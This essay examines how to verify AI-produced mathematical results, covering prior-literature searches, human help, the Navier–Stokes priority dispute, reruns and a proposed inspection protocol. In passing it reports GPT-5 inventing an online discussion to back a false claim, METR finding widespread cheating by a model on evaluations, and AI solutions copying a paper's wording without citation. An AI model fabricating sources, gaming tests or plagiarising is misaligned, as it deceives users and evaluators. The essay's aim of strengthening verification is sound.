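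Feng and colleagues found that the slowest step was checking whether those answers were already in the literature. At one point they counted nine new autonomous solutions. The count fell when they searched further, when they consulted outside experts, and again after publication, ending at four. None of the solutions was dropped because of a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research*, which appeared several months later, still gives the number as five.

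The same survey summarises a public wiki of AI work on Erdős problems, with data up to 30 June 2026. In about 60 cases an AI obtained a result with little human involvement and nobody has found comparable literature. In about 25 others, somebody found comparable literature afterwards. So roughly three in ten of the results that at first seemed new had a predecessor. The proportion should be lower for a famous question such as the unit distance problem, because many experts know its literature well.

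The AI solution to Problem 728 was checked thoroughly for both human help and earlier solutions. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that some people mistakenly thought one of the AI's outputs had used a person's mathematical observation, which would have meant the result was not fully autonomous. Tao vouched for its autonomy. A forum member called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that an AI was said to have solved, then searched for one and found nothing.

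A failed search like this is useful evidence, but not proof, that no earlier solution exists. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an earlier solution exists, and that a good search would find it 70% of the time (an invented figure). If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.70), or about 11%.

In Problem 728, an AI seems to have proved something new without help, but using largely borrowed ideas. Kevin Barreto, who helped to obtain the result and is one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the solution closely follows earlier human arguments. It appears to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance.

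### What a model absorbs in training

Four of Aletheia's 13 correct answers were solutions that it wrote itself but that people later found in the literature. Feng and colleagues scanned its logs to make sure that it had not copied the published versions. They could not rule out that it had learned the solutions in training, and they warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces what it has learned without crediting the source.

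A conversation log doesn't show when a model uses something it learned in training. Training adjusts the model's weights, which the model uses to generate every token, so it can draw on what it learned without sending a query or opening a file. An argument the model recalls may look exactly like one it has just worked out. A company could search its training data for the argument's source, but finding it would show only that the model could have learned the argument there.

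One of the clearest examples comes from the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, whose account Bubeck and colleagues include as a cautionary tale. Guruswami and Gopalan considered n points, with a line joining every pair. A parity check selects some of these lines, and a set of lines passes the check if it contains an even number of the selected ones. They asked how many checks are needed so that every clique, meaning all the lines among some group of two or more points, fails at least one.

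GPT-5 soon found that about n checks are enough, but then claimed that no smaller number would do. It gave several faulty arguments, one of which contained the beginnings of a good idea, and invented an online discussion in which either Guruswami or Gopalan had supposedly received that answer. When they challenged GPT-5, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction showing that this number is also enough.

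They soon learned that Noga Alon, later one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, had published the full answer nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. When asked whether it knew anything about the question, a new session of GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper.

Without that discovery, the conversation would have looked like good evidence of independent work, because it contained failed attempts, a half-right idea and a correction under pressure. The same features make the unit distance trace convincing as a record of a search. GPT-5 may have rederived part of the argument rather than recalling it, but these features do not show which it did.

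Resemblance can also mislead by suggesting that a proof drew on earlier work when it may not have. Alon and colleagues write that the unit distance argument relies on ideas that one may attribute, "at least in retrospect", to several earlier authors. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, for example, had used small primes that split, together with the pigeonhole principle, to produce a useful element of a number field, but they needed only one such element and the unit distance proof needs a great many. Hendrik Lenstra had used infinite towers of fields to construct codes, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman had used them to pack spheres.

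When experts recognise related work "in retrospect", with the finished proof in front of them, they show only where similar ideas had already appeared. There is so much related work that the model could have learned the general approach from any one of these sources, from several, or from none.

A difference between the proof and a supposed source can be more informative. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to build a tower in which infinitely many primes split. The model used a weaker version of their argument, and so had to balance the number of splitting primes carefully against the size of the fields. Alon and colleagues call this unnecessarily subtle, because the stronger theorem removes the difficulty. If the model had been consulting that paper, it would probably have used the stronger theorem. It may still have partly remembered the work, which would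 also fit the passage in the trace where it lists several names for a theorem without identifying it exactly.

### First Proof and the problem of human help

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to rule out memorised answers by publishing ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already solved each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but the answers had never appeared online, in a talk or in any public forum. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

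They also tried each candidate question on AI systems and kept only those for which the systems found no earlier answer. They turned off the option to share data for training, but the tests still exposed the questions, though not the answers. They noted that Google would keep the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, and that OpenAI's terms seemed to allow it to keep a conversation longer after removing the user's identity.

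This design strongly protects against models recalling answers, but they could still recall methods. They could also search the internet freely. In a second round of ten problems in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, found that three AI systems had solved one problem by translating a proof of a similar result that the problem's author had already published. Several solutions repeated the earlier paper's phrasing line by line without citing it, including unusual terms such as "T-patterns" and the labels B, T, D and H.

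Shared labels are much better evidence than shared mathematics that a system used an earlier paper. Two people may find the same argument because it is the natural one, but they are very unlikely to choose the same four letters and the same invented vocabulary. The labels don't show whether the system downloaded the paper or remembered it from training, though a log of the files it fetched would help to establish this.

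The organisers of the first round asked participants to share complete transcripts, but could not require them to. The rules excluded mathematical input from people, as Scientific American reported, but nobody checked whether participants complied.

| Who attempted the ten problems | Correct solutions | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers, using public models | 2 | One attempt per question, with no follow-up |
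| OpenAI, using an internal model | About 5 | Suggestions, requests for clarification and selection by people |
| Google DeepMind, using Aletheia | 6, by majority vote of its assessors | None, according to Google |

The first figure comes from The Sociable, and the other two from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The two companies at least partially solved eight problems between them, while everyone else managed three. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* suggests the gap could come from stronger unreleased models, better software around them, or undisclosed help from mathematicians.

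OpenAI disclosed a good deal of its own help. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision" and then lists what people did:

- They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
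- For some problems they chose the best of a few attempts.

A person can help in these ways without supplying a key idea. Asking a model to clarify a step hints that the step may be weak. Suggesting an earlier strategy rules out many others. Choosing among attempts requires someone who can recognise a good proof, and it raises the apparent success rate. If a model solves a problem one time in five, five independent attempts will include at least one success about 67% of the time.

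The results also came from several versions of a model still in training. The first solved two problems, and later ones solved about three more. People could also misjudge the proofs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, at first listed six solutions as probably correct, but the company withdrew the one for problem 2 after the organisers published their commentary. According to The Sociable, he conceded that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

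OpenAI later added an appendix of prompt patterns and examples that "aim to simulate" the manual interactions. The appendix is an after-the-fact account of the human help, not a log, so it shows roughly what kind of prompting OpenAI used but not which hint came before which idea.

Google's team wrote that its method involved "absolutely no human intervention". That may well be true, but outsiders could not verify it in February. Abouzaid and colleagues rate the AI systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second, when they ran every test themselves and required logs of the input, output and reasoning.

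### Where the Navier–Stokes proof came from

The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof involves earlier literature, tools and human help. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. A closely related problem concerns the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). In both cases, mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid's speed could become infinite in finite time, which they call blowup.

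Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They add together an infinite sequence of flows that each behave well alone but whose sum blows up. By 2023 the method had worked for a version of the Euler equations in which an irregular outside force acts on the fluid, but the Clay problem requires a smooth force.

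Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the Jacobian counterexample, spent about a year extending this work with several AI models, including OpenAI's. The two efforts then overlapped.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge have a proof, checked in Lean, of blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth force |
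| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that somebody has solved two of the Clay problems, and starts its own effort |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking it in Lean and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, shortly before midnight |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

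OpenAI says it tried all the open Clay problems because of the rumours and the strength of its new model. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on that problem used about 130 billion output tokens, more than a million times the length of the published unit distance trace. Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts it at $6–10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices.

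Before publication, Bubeck told Alpöge in a message that the proof had needed "very little human input". According to OpenAI's own account, its staff steered the agents repeatedly. They gave some groups of agents a version of the problem to prove and others a version to disprove. They also set easier problems, including the Euler equations with no outside force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. They then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and added the Euler solution to the agents' prompts. Later they used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

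According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. This is compatible with the steering, since people can decide where to concentrate effort without understanding the details, and such decisions are often a large part of research. The agents may have supplied every mathematical idea, while people and Codex did much to decide which ones were kept.

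**Who claims priority for what?** OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with the Euler equations under a smooth force, and claims to have been first with Navier–Stokes. The pair say they have an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, so they do not claim to have solved the Clay problem first. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI's proof drew on the pair's work.

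Buckmaster told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more about the pair's work than it admitted. He added that the agents, rather than any person, might be the ones who knew. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly.

Similarity between the proofs cannot settle this. Bubeck said at a press briefing that OpenAI's model had solved its Euler problem by entirely different means from the pair's, Scientific American reported. The magazine adds that the full Navier–Stokes solution used a method similar to theirs. But both teams relied heavily on publicly available papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which would make the proofs similar even if neither team knew anything about the other. The official problem also allows for a smooth force, so the agents did not need a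 tip to consider one.

Comparing OpenAI's proof with the pair's unpublished drafts could provide a better test. If the proof shared an arbitrary choice with a draft from August, and that choice appeared nowhere in the earlier literature, independent discovery would become much less plausible. The comparison would have to use the agents' original messages as well as the paper, because another model could have altered the argument while writing it up.

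There are several ways in which information could have reached OpenAI's system, and each would leave a different record.

**People could have passed on the method.** OpenAI says it heard only a rumour and realised later that it concerned Alpöge. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described "rumors on the internet". The mathematical physicist Peter Woit reports in *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) that he could find no such rumour online before 4 September, three days after the effort began. This suggests that the news arrived privately, though he may have missed an earlier post. Dated internal messages and the first prompts would show what the staff knew.

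Even a rumour without any mathematics can help, because a company can infer from it that a problem is probably within reach. OpenAI acted on that information by committing an amount of computing that few others could afford.

**The agents could have found the drafts.** Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, denied that anyone there had read what the pair typed and said that the model had no live web access, TNW reported. The drafts were also not public at the time. The agents' tool logs and the stored copy of the internet would confirm this. Brown also acknowledged that the company's monitoring had once covered only deployed models, and an earlier incident went undetected. The logs would therefore be more reassuring than the fact that monitoring raised no alarm.

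**The model could have trained on the drafts.** Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI writes that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but "cannot rule out" the possibility. The timing does not exclude it either, because the new model was still training during the effort and OpenAI switched its agents to a later version partway through.

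This is the hardest possibility to test, because the agents' logs could be complete and still contain no sign of it. TNW notes that it would help to know which products and plans the pair used, and whether those plans allowed OpenAI to train on their data. If the plans did not allow it and OpenAI followed its own rules, this explanation fails. If the plans did allow it, investigators would need to know which data went into each version of the model and when. Finding the drafts in that data would show that the model had access to them, but not that they contributed to the result.

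The two sides also disagree about a private discussion of credit. Buckmaster says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work, and that they were discussing a possible rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author. No independent investigation has tested either account. Such a rewrite could have been easier to read, but its author list would not have reliably shown who or what had found the argument.

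Woit proposes that mathematicians adopt a rule from experimental science and require anyone who uses AI agents to explain in detail how they obtained the result. He wants the explanation to include the agents, training data, prompts and dates. The advisory group on AI and mathematics later published a less demanding disclosure list, which includes prompts but not training data. One reader of Woit's post objected that nobody asks people to make their inspiration reproducible. Woit answered that he wanted an explanation, not reproducibility, so that mathematicians could understand the new tools.

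Another reader pointed out that Alpöge had not released prompts or transcripts for his own AI results either. The same standard should apply to him. The pair's session logs would show when they had each idea, how much came from a model, and what role Anthropic's internal models played. Bubeck says the pair admitted using those internal models for the Euler proof.

Disputes like this are older than AI. In a comment on the same post, Peter Shor recalled a mathematician who mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher elsewhere, and soon after saw that researcher post a similar result. The mathematician could do little to set the record straight. AI agents at least produce records that could settle such a dispute, if the company holding them is willing to show them.

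### Giving credit when the source is unknown

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) addresses attribution without relying on those records. It warns that models trained on published work often fail to cite the human work they combine. A working group published the declaration on 2 June after a conference in Leiden, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

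The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the AI systems and other software they used, in a separate section of each paper. Because these tools are bad at crediting ideas, it also asks authors to search for the sources that made a result possible. If they cannot attribute an idea satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper. Under the declaration, only humans can be authors, and they remain responsible for correctness and citations.

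Under this approach, an author can cite Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna because their work contains the relevant ideas, without first proving that the model used it. This is fairer to earlier authors than waiting for evidence that only a company could provide. However, it does not help readers judge what the model can do, because a citation added afterwards does not show whether the model remembered the idea or rediscovered it.

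The declaration also assumes that a paper has human authors who can carry out the search, but OpenAI credited its 722 October manuscripts to the company alone. The declaration calls on collaborations with industry to meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of their colleagues, but it cannot enforce this. Searching the literature for 722 manuscripts would take considerable work, given that a DeepMind team with specialists found the search for 13 solutions harder than checking the proofs. Feng and colleagues published their classification as an upper bound on novelty and added notes beneath individual problems as new information came in.

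## Running the problem again under outside control

Tool logs and literature searches provide evidence only about a run that has already happened. Running the model on the same problem again tests whether it finds the result from the stated prompt, how often it succeeds, and whether it uses the same approach each time.

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so two runs from the same prompt soon diverge. Unlike a published trace, a new run is evidence of how often the model succeeds, because nobody chose it for its outcome. Suppose one reader thinks a model solves a problem in half its attempts, and another thinks it does so once in a thousand. A success in a single new run is 500 times as likely if the first reader is right.

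New runs are weaker evidence about how the original proof was found. If 20 new runs all reached a proof through number fields, that would show the model has a strong tendency to use that approach, and the original run probably used it too. But someone could still have typed in a hint during the original run, and no later run would reveal it.

### Success rates on the unit distance problem

After checking the unit distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. According to Understanding AI, the company's chart shows that the internal model succeeded about half the time even with the largest token budget.

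If that is right, the original success was not a fluke, since two attempts at the largest budget would produce at least one proof 75% of the time. But the text of OpenAI's announcement does not give the budget of the original run, the number of runs behind the chart or the way the company graded them. The number of runs matters because five successes in ten are compatible with any true rate between about 19% and 81%, while fifty in a hundred narrow the range to roughly 40–60%. OpenAI also ran this test itself, so the repeat was not under outside control.

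Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, also got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. This happened within days of the announcement, and the model was already public, so it had almost certainly not learned the solution in training.

What Ma's experiment shows depends on the hint, which the article does not describe. Telling the model to look for a counterexample would reveal only the first hint on Timothy Gowers's list, while telling it to use fields of growing degree would reveal the idea that OpenAI's model twice set aside. Ma could also consult the solution when choosing the hint. The experiment suggests that a public model could do most of the work of solving the problem, but it does not test OpenAI's claim that its own model started from a neutral prompt.

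A prompt's wording can affect the success rate even when it contains no mathematical hint. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who have solved several Erdős problems with public models, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Barreto describes their solution as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". OpenAI seems to have had the same difficulty. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line from the October prompt telling the model to resolve the problem even if it is "open". An outsider who entered only the conjecture might therefore fail several times and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had exaggerated.

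A rerun also has to include whatever people did between prompts. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price solved a problem about sets of whole numbers by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. Quanta Magazine reports that Price usually gives each solution to a fresh session for checking and continues until one looks workable. If he did that here, a single run from the bare statement would underestimate how well his method works, even though the public model and short prompt make his result look easy to repeat.

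### Repeating the AlphaProof Nexus results

Some of the best evidence from repeated runs concerns AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with Lean. In May 2026 its developers announced that it had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. They also tried a basic agent, in which one model alternates between writing a proof and reading Lean's error messages. They reported that it solved the same problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

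In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work outside DeepMind. Their program, also called h1, gives a model an efficient connection to Lean and keeps it working until it finds a proof or runs out of budget. They tested it on five of the open Erdős problems, using the same language model as AlphaProof Nexus. One long attempt with h1 did better than three attempts by DeepMind's basic agent, at a lower average cost per success. It also achieved a better combination of cost and success than the full system.

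These results make it much less likely that the proofs depended on a lucky run or on DeepMind's more elaborate setup. Lean checked every proof, which avoids arguments over grading. The results do not show that h1 found the proofs the same way AlphaProof Nexus did. Showing that would require comparing the proofs and the working behind them.

Others can repeat a test more thoroughly if they know which problems the original system failed to solve. AlphaProof Nexus also attempted 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), and DeepMind reported that it solved 44, or 9%. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave the same 492 to three general-purpose models, with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. These newer models might have seen some of the 38 proofs DeepMind had released in their training data, but those proofs cover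 only 8% of the conjectures and cannot account for most of the successes.

A failure to repeat a result is harder to interpret. *Maestro* (2026) reports three runs of a plain agent on each problem in FATE-X, a set of 100 problems in advanced algebra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all three runs on 28 problems, but proved 14 of them in a single run of Maestro, a system in which a coordinator directs the search. Claude Fable 5 failed every plain run on 16 problems and proved 9 of them with Maestro. If outsiders fail to repeat a company's result with a simpler setup, the model may still have found it as the company described.

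Researchers also disagree about what counts as one attempt. Moalla and colleagues point out that one attempt by the system Goedel-Architect may include 16 revisions of its plan, while one by AxProverBase may include 50 rounds of work. Both count as a single attempt in published success rates. A company could likewise call a run "one attempt" whether it lasted ten minutes or a week.

### How publication spoils a rerun

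Once a proof is public, a model can succeed by finding it online or recalling it from training. The people running the test also know the answer and may steer the model towards it without meaning to. Even the choice of problem is a hint that a model can solve it, because nobody would ask for a rerun of a problem that no model had solved.

A rerun may even start from the proof itself. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* reports that the AI system Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January 2026, and that the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on that proof the same day to simplify it, which gave a new proof. The second run was useful for readers, but it did not test whether Aristotle could find the argument unaided.

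A training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, can control for recall. A model whose cutoff precedes a proof's publication cannot have learned the proof from the published version. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) uses this kind of control to test whether a well-designed agent can work in Minilang, a proof language that the underlying model had rarely or never encountered. The test uses a model older than the public release of a large collection of Minilang proofs.

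A company may add material newer than the stated cutoff in later stages of training, so the release date of a fixed version is a safer guide. Moalla and colleagues use this stricter rule when they treat the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad as new only to models released before the competition. A cutoff also doesn't prevent a model from searching the web or getting a hint from someone who has read the proof. And a model whose data ended in April 2026 could still have learned Hajir and Maire's theorems from the earlier literature, as the original model apparently had.

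The best model for a rerun is the exact version that found the result. Waiting for a public release may make the rerun less informative. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 came from an internal version of Astra. Outsiders can now use GPT-6 Astra, but if OpenAI kept training the model after 1 August, the public version may have learned the ten solutions.

Inspectors would also have to check that the model had not cheated each time it solved the problem again. R&D World reports that the evaluator METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested. METR was trying to estimate the length of software task that the model could complete half the time, and the cheating was so common that the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. A model with web access could cheat on a famous solved problem by looking up the published solution.

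A formal check can also go wrong if the problem is misstated. Moalla and colleagues found that their system could quickly disprove the Poincaré conjecture as it appeared in a public collection of Lean statements, because the statement lacked one of the assumptions. Inspectors who only counted proofs that Lean accepted might credit a model with solving the intended problem when it had solved a different one.

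### The problems a model did not solve

OpenAI's October release contained 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, a rate of roughly 9.3%. If 63% of the families fully solve their problems, as Leech and colleagues report, the rate for full solutions is closer to 6%. They also note that OpenAI had earlier claimed 45%. The two lists of problems may have differed in difficulty, but readers cannot tell without seeing which problems the model failed to solve. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company has not released this data.

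OpenAI also selected which results to release, publishing those it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model may therefore have solved more than 372 problems, and the published results may be more impressive than its usual work.

Even less is public about the August release. Willison pointed out at the time that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent money on without solving them. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions. Nobody has confirmed this figure.

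| Project | Problems attempted | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| h1, open problems already stated in Lean | 236 | 8 | 3.4% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 500, by rumour | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 families | 9.3% |

These rates do not rank the systems, because the problems differ in difficulty and the projects counted successes by different rules. *From Solvers to Research* similarly warns against reading Aletheia's 13 correct answers on 700 Erdős problems as a success rate, partly because nobody had checked separately that all 700 were open.

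An overall success rate is also weak evidence about any single result. Suppose two models each solve 372 of 4,000 problems in one attempt per problem. The first has a 90% chance of solving each of 400 problems and a 1 in 300 chance on each of the other 3,600, so it would typically solve 360 of the first group and 12 of the second. The second model has a 9.3% chance on every problem. The two releases would look alike, but reruns would quickly distinguish them. If inspectors picked 30 published results at random from each release and ran each problem once more, they could expect about 26 successes from the first model and only about three from the second.

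Failures also change how a reader should interpret the trace of a success. Arul Shankar saw good intuition in the unit distance trace, partly because the model was willing to try long shots. If the model tried just as many long shots in its failed attempts on other problems, the trace would be better evidence of persistence than of intuition. Failed runs on the unit distance problem itself would be the most useful. OpenAI should have many of them, since Understanding AI reads the chart as showing that the model failed about half the time even at the largest budget. Readers could check whether the model also reached the idea of a fixed prime in those runs and dropped it, or never reached it.

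Checking OpenAI's statement that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent also requires this information. Engadget reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. That is fair, and it does not imply that the claims are false. But a public release would not be enough if the released version had been trained on the October papers. Supervised tests of the frozen model could settle more without any release.

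### How many runs are enough

If a model solves a problem with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves the problem in 5% of runs, inspectors need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If they stopped after ten, they would see no successes about 60% of the time, and might wrongly accuse the company of making up its result.

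If every run fails, the same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So 59 failures in a row suggest a rate below about 5%, and 300 suggest a rate below about 1%. The approximation fails when n is small. After three failures, as with the plain agent in *Maestro*, the exact formula allows a rate as high as 63%.

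OpenAI says the average October result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. The table uses those figures to show what would be needed for a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate per run | Runs needed | Thinking time | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 15 hours | $500–$5,000 |
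| 20% | 14 | 42 hours | $1,400–$14,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 177 hours | $5,900–$59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 897 hours | $29,900–$299,000 |

Inspectors can run many attempts at once, so 177 hours of thinking need not take a week. They also need only a few attempts to refute a high claimed success rate. A model that succeeds half the time would have only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row.

But the average may be far off for a particular problem. For example, nine results that took one hour each and one that took 21 hours would also average three hours. According to thezvi, the figure is an average per solution found, which would leave out failed runs. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, OpenAI used about 32 hours of thinking for every family it published, and failed runs may well have lasted longer than successful ones. The result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function did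 not come from the standard procedure, so it could have needed far more time.

Inspectors also can't replace one long run with several short ones. Some proofs in Moalla and colleagues' experiments came from single attempts lasting up to 95 hours. On the five Erdős problems, they found that extending an attempt could cost less than starting again. A model that needs 30 hours to develop an idea might never succeed in ten runs of three hours, so each new run needs at least the original's budget.

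### A worked inspection

The first First Proof round shows why an inspection has to begin before the result is known. The Stack reports that OpenAI's researchers did not keep clear transcripts of their exchanges with the model. They later developed a method that they said would give similar results without human intervention, but they had tested it on only one of the proofs. Rerunning the problems now would not reveal what people told the model in February.

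Suppose OpenAI had planned for an inspection before it ran its model on the unit distance problem. It could have gone as follows, with invented numbers for the outcomes:

1. Before grading any run, OpenAI computes a cryptographic hash of the raw trace, the prompt, the tool log and the model's weights, and publishes the hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file changes the string completely, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same string.
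2. After the announcement, the inspectors compute the hashes again. If they match, nobody has altered the files since OpenAI published the originals. Hashes for the failed runs also give a minimum number of attempts.
3. The inspectors pass the raw trace through the frozen model and calculate how probable each token was, given the prompt and the text before it. A sentence added by an editor would often contain tokens with unusually low probabilities. They then compare the raw trace with the version for the public.
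4. Both sides agree in writing on the prompt, the tools, the budget per run, the number of runs and the method of grading. They turn off web access and settle on 20 runs. If the true success rate is 50%, five or fewer proofs would occur only about 2% of the time, so they agree that such a result would count against OpenAI's figure.
5. The model produces 11 proofs. Mathematicians who have not read the original trace list the main ideas in each. All 11 use a fixed prime in fields of growing degree, but only two use 3-towers. The main idea is therefore the model's usual route, while the choice of 3-towers was a peculiarity of the original run.
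6. The inspectors start 20 more runs and remove the key idea. Whenever the model proposes a fixed prime in fields of growing degree, a monitoring program deletes the passage and has the model write something else. None of the runs produces a proof, so the success rate without the idea is probably below 14%.
7. In a final 20 runs, the program interrupts the model just as often but deletes unrelated passages. If about half of these runs succeed, the interruptions alone do not explain the failures in step 6.

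If some runs in step 6 succeeded, their proofs would be interesting in themselves because they would show a second route to the theorem.

The hashes don't prevent OpenAI from inventing a trace and hashing that, or from running extra attempts without recording them. Step 3 makes an invented trace harder to pass off as real, since every sentence would have to look like something the model would write after the stated prompt. But if the company had trained the model on hints about the problem, the trace and all the new runs could look normal, and only an inspection of the training data could reveal the hints.

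The three sets total 60 runs, which would take 180 hours at the October average. By Leech and colleagues' estimate, they would cost between $6,000 and $60,000, not including the mathematicians' time.

### Levels of access

Outsiders can do parts of this inspection with much less access than the whole requires.

| Access | What outsiders can check | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Public files | Whether the trace fits the prompt and the proof | OpenAI's unit distance documents |
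| A released model | How often that version succeeds | Price's and Ma's use of public models |
| Raw traces for selected readers | What editors cut or reworded | Epoch AI's study of o3-mini-high |
| An unreleased model and its raw chain of thought | Success rates and routes, before publication spoils the test | METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Supervised work on company premises | The frozen model, its internal activity, full logs and training data | Secure rooms for confidential government statistics |

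METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest precedent for repeating a mathematical discovery under outside control. R&D World reports that OpenAI let METR test the model before its release and read the raw chain of thought. Mathematicians with the same access could have repeated a sample of the October results before the papers went online.

Running the problem again is not enough to answer some questions. In its own report on that model, METR (2026) says that outsiders cannot use a normal pre-release test to establish whether training is making models better at evading monitoring, because this requires deep access to internal systems. Establishing whether drafts by Buckmaster and Alpöge entered the training data of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model also requires such access.

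Statistics offices have long given that kind of access to confidential records. Approved researchers work in a secure room, and officials check every table before it leaves the room. Courts use a similar arrangement when experts in a patent dispute have to read a company's source code. Inspectors of a mathematical result could read raw traces and order new runs in such a room, then take out only counts, short descriptions and agreed quotations.

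The organisers of First Proof used a simpler form of outside control in the second round, running every test themselves. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026), the entrants were ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems built by university groups, so the round did not test the companies' unreleased models.

It may also be hard to find inspectors who are both expert and independent. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine outside mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving academia for OpenAI, as Quanta Magazine reports. He commented before the move, but a company's future employees are not ideal inspectors of its work. A mathematical organisation could choose the panel and ask its members to disclose any plans to join the company. Closer cooperation has some support. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit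 on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry recommend lasting partnerships between the three, guided by the mathematical community.

### Cost, copying and security

Cost is a weak objection to rerunning the problem behind an ordinary October result. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI put millions of dollars of computing into the Millennium Prize Problems, so even the upper estimate for 60 runs would add little to its spending on mathematics. Inspectors could also check a random sample instead of every result. One new run for each of 30 results would take about 90 hours of thinking at the average rate.

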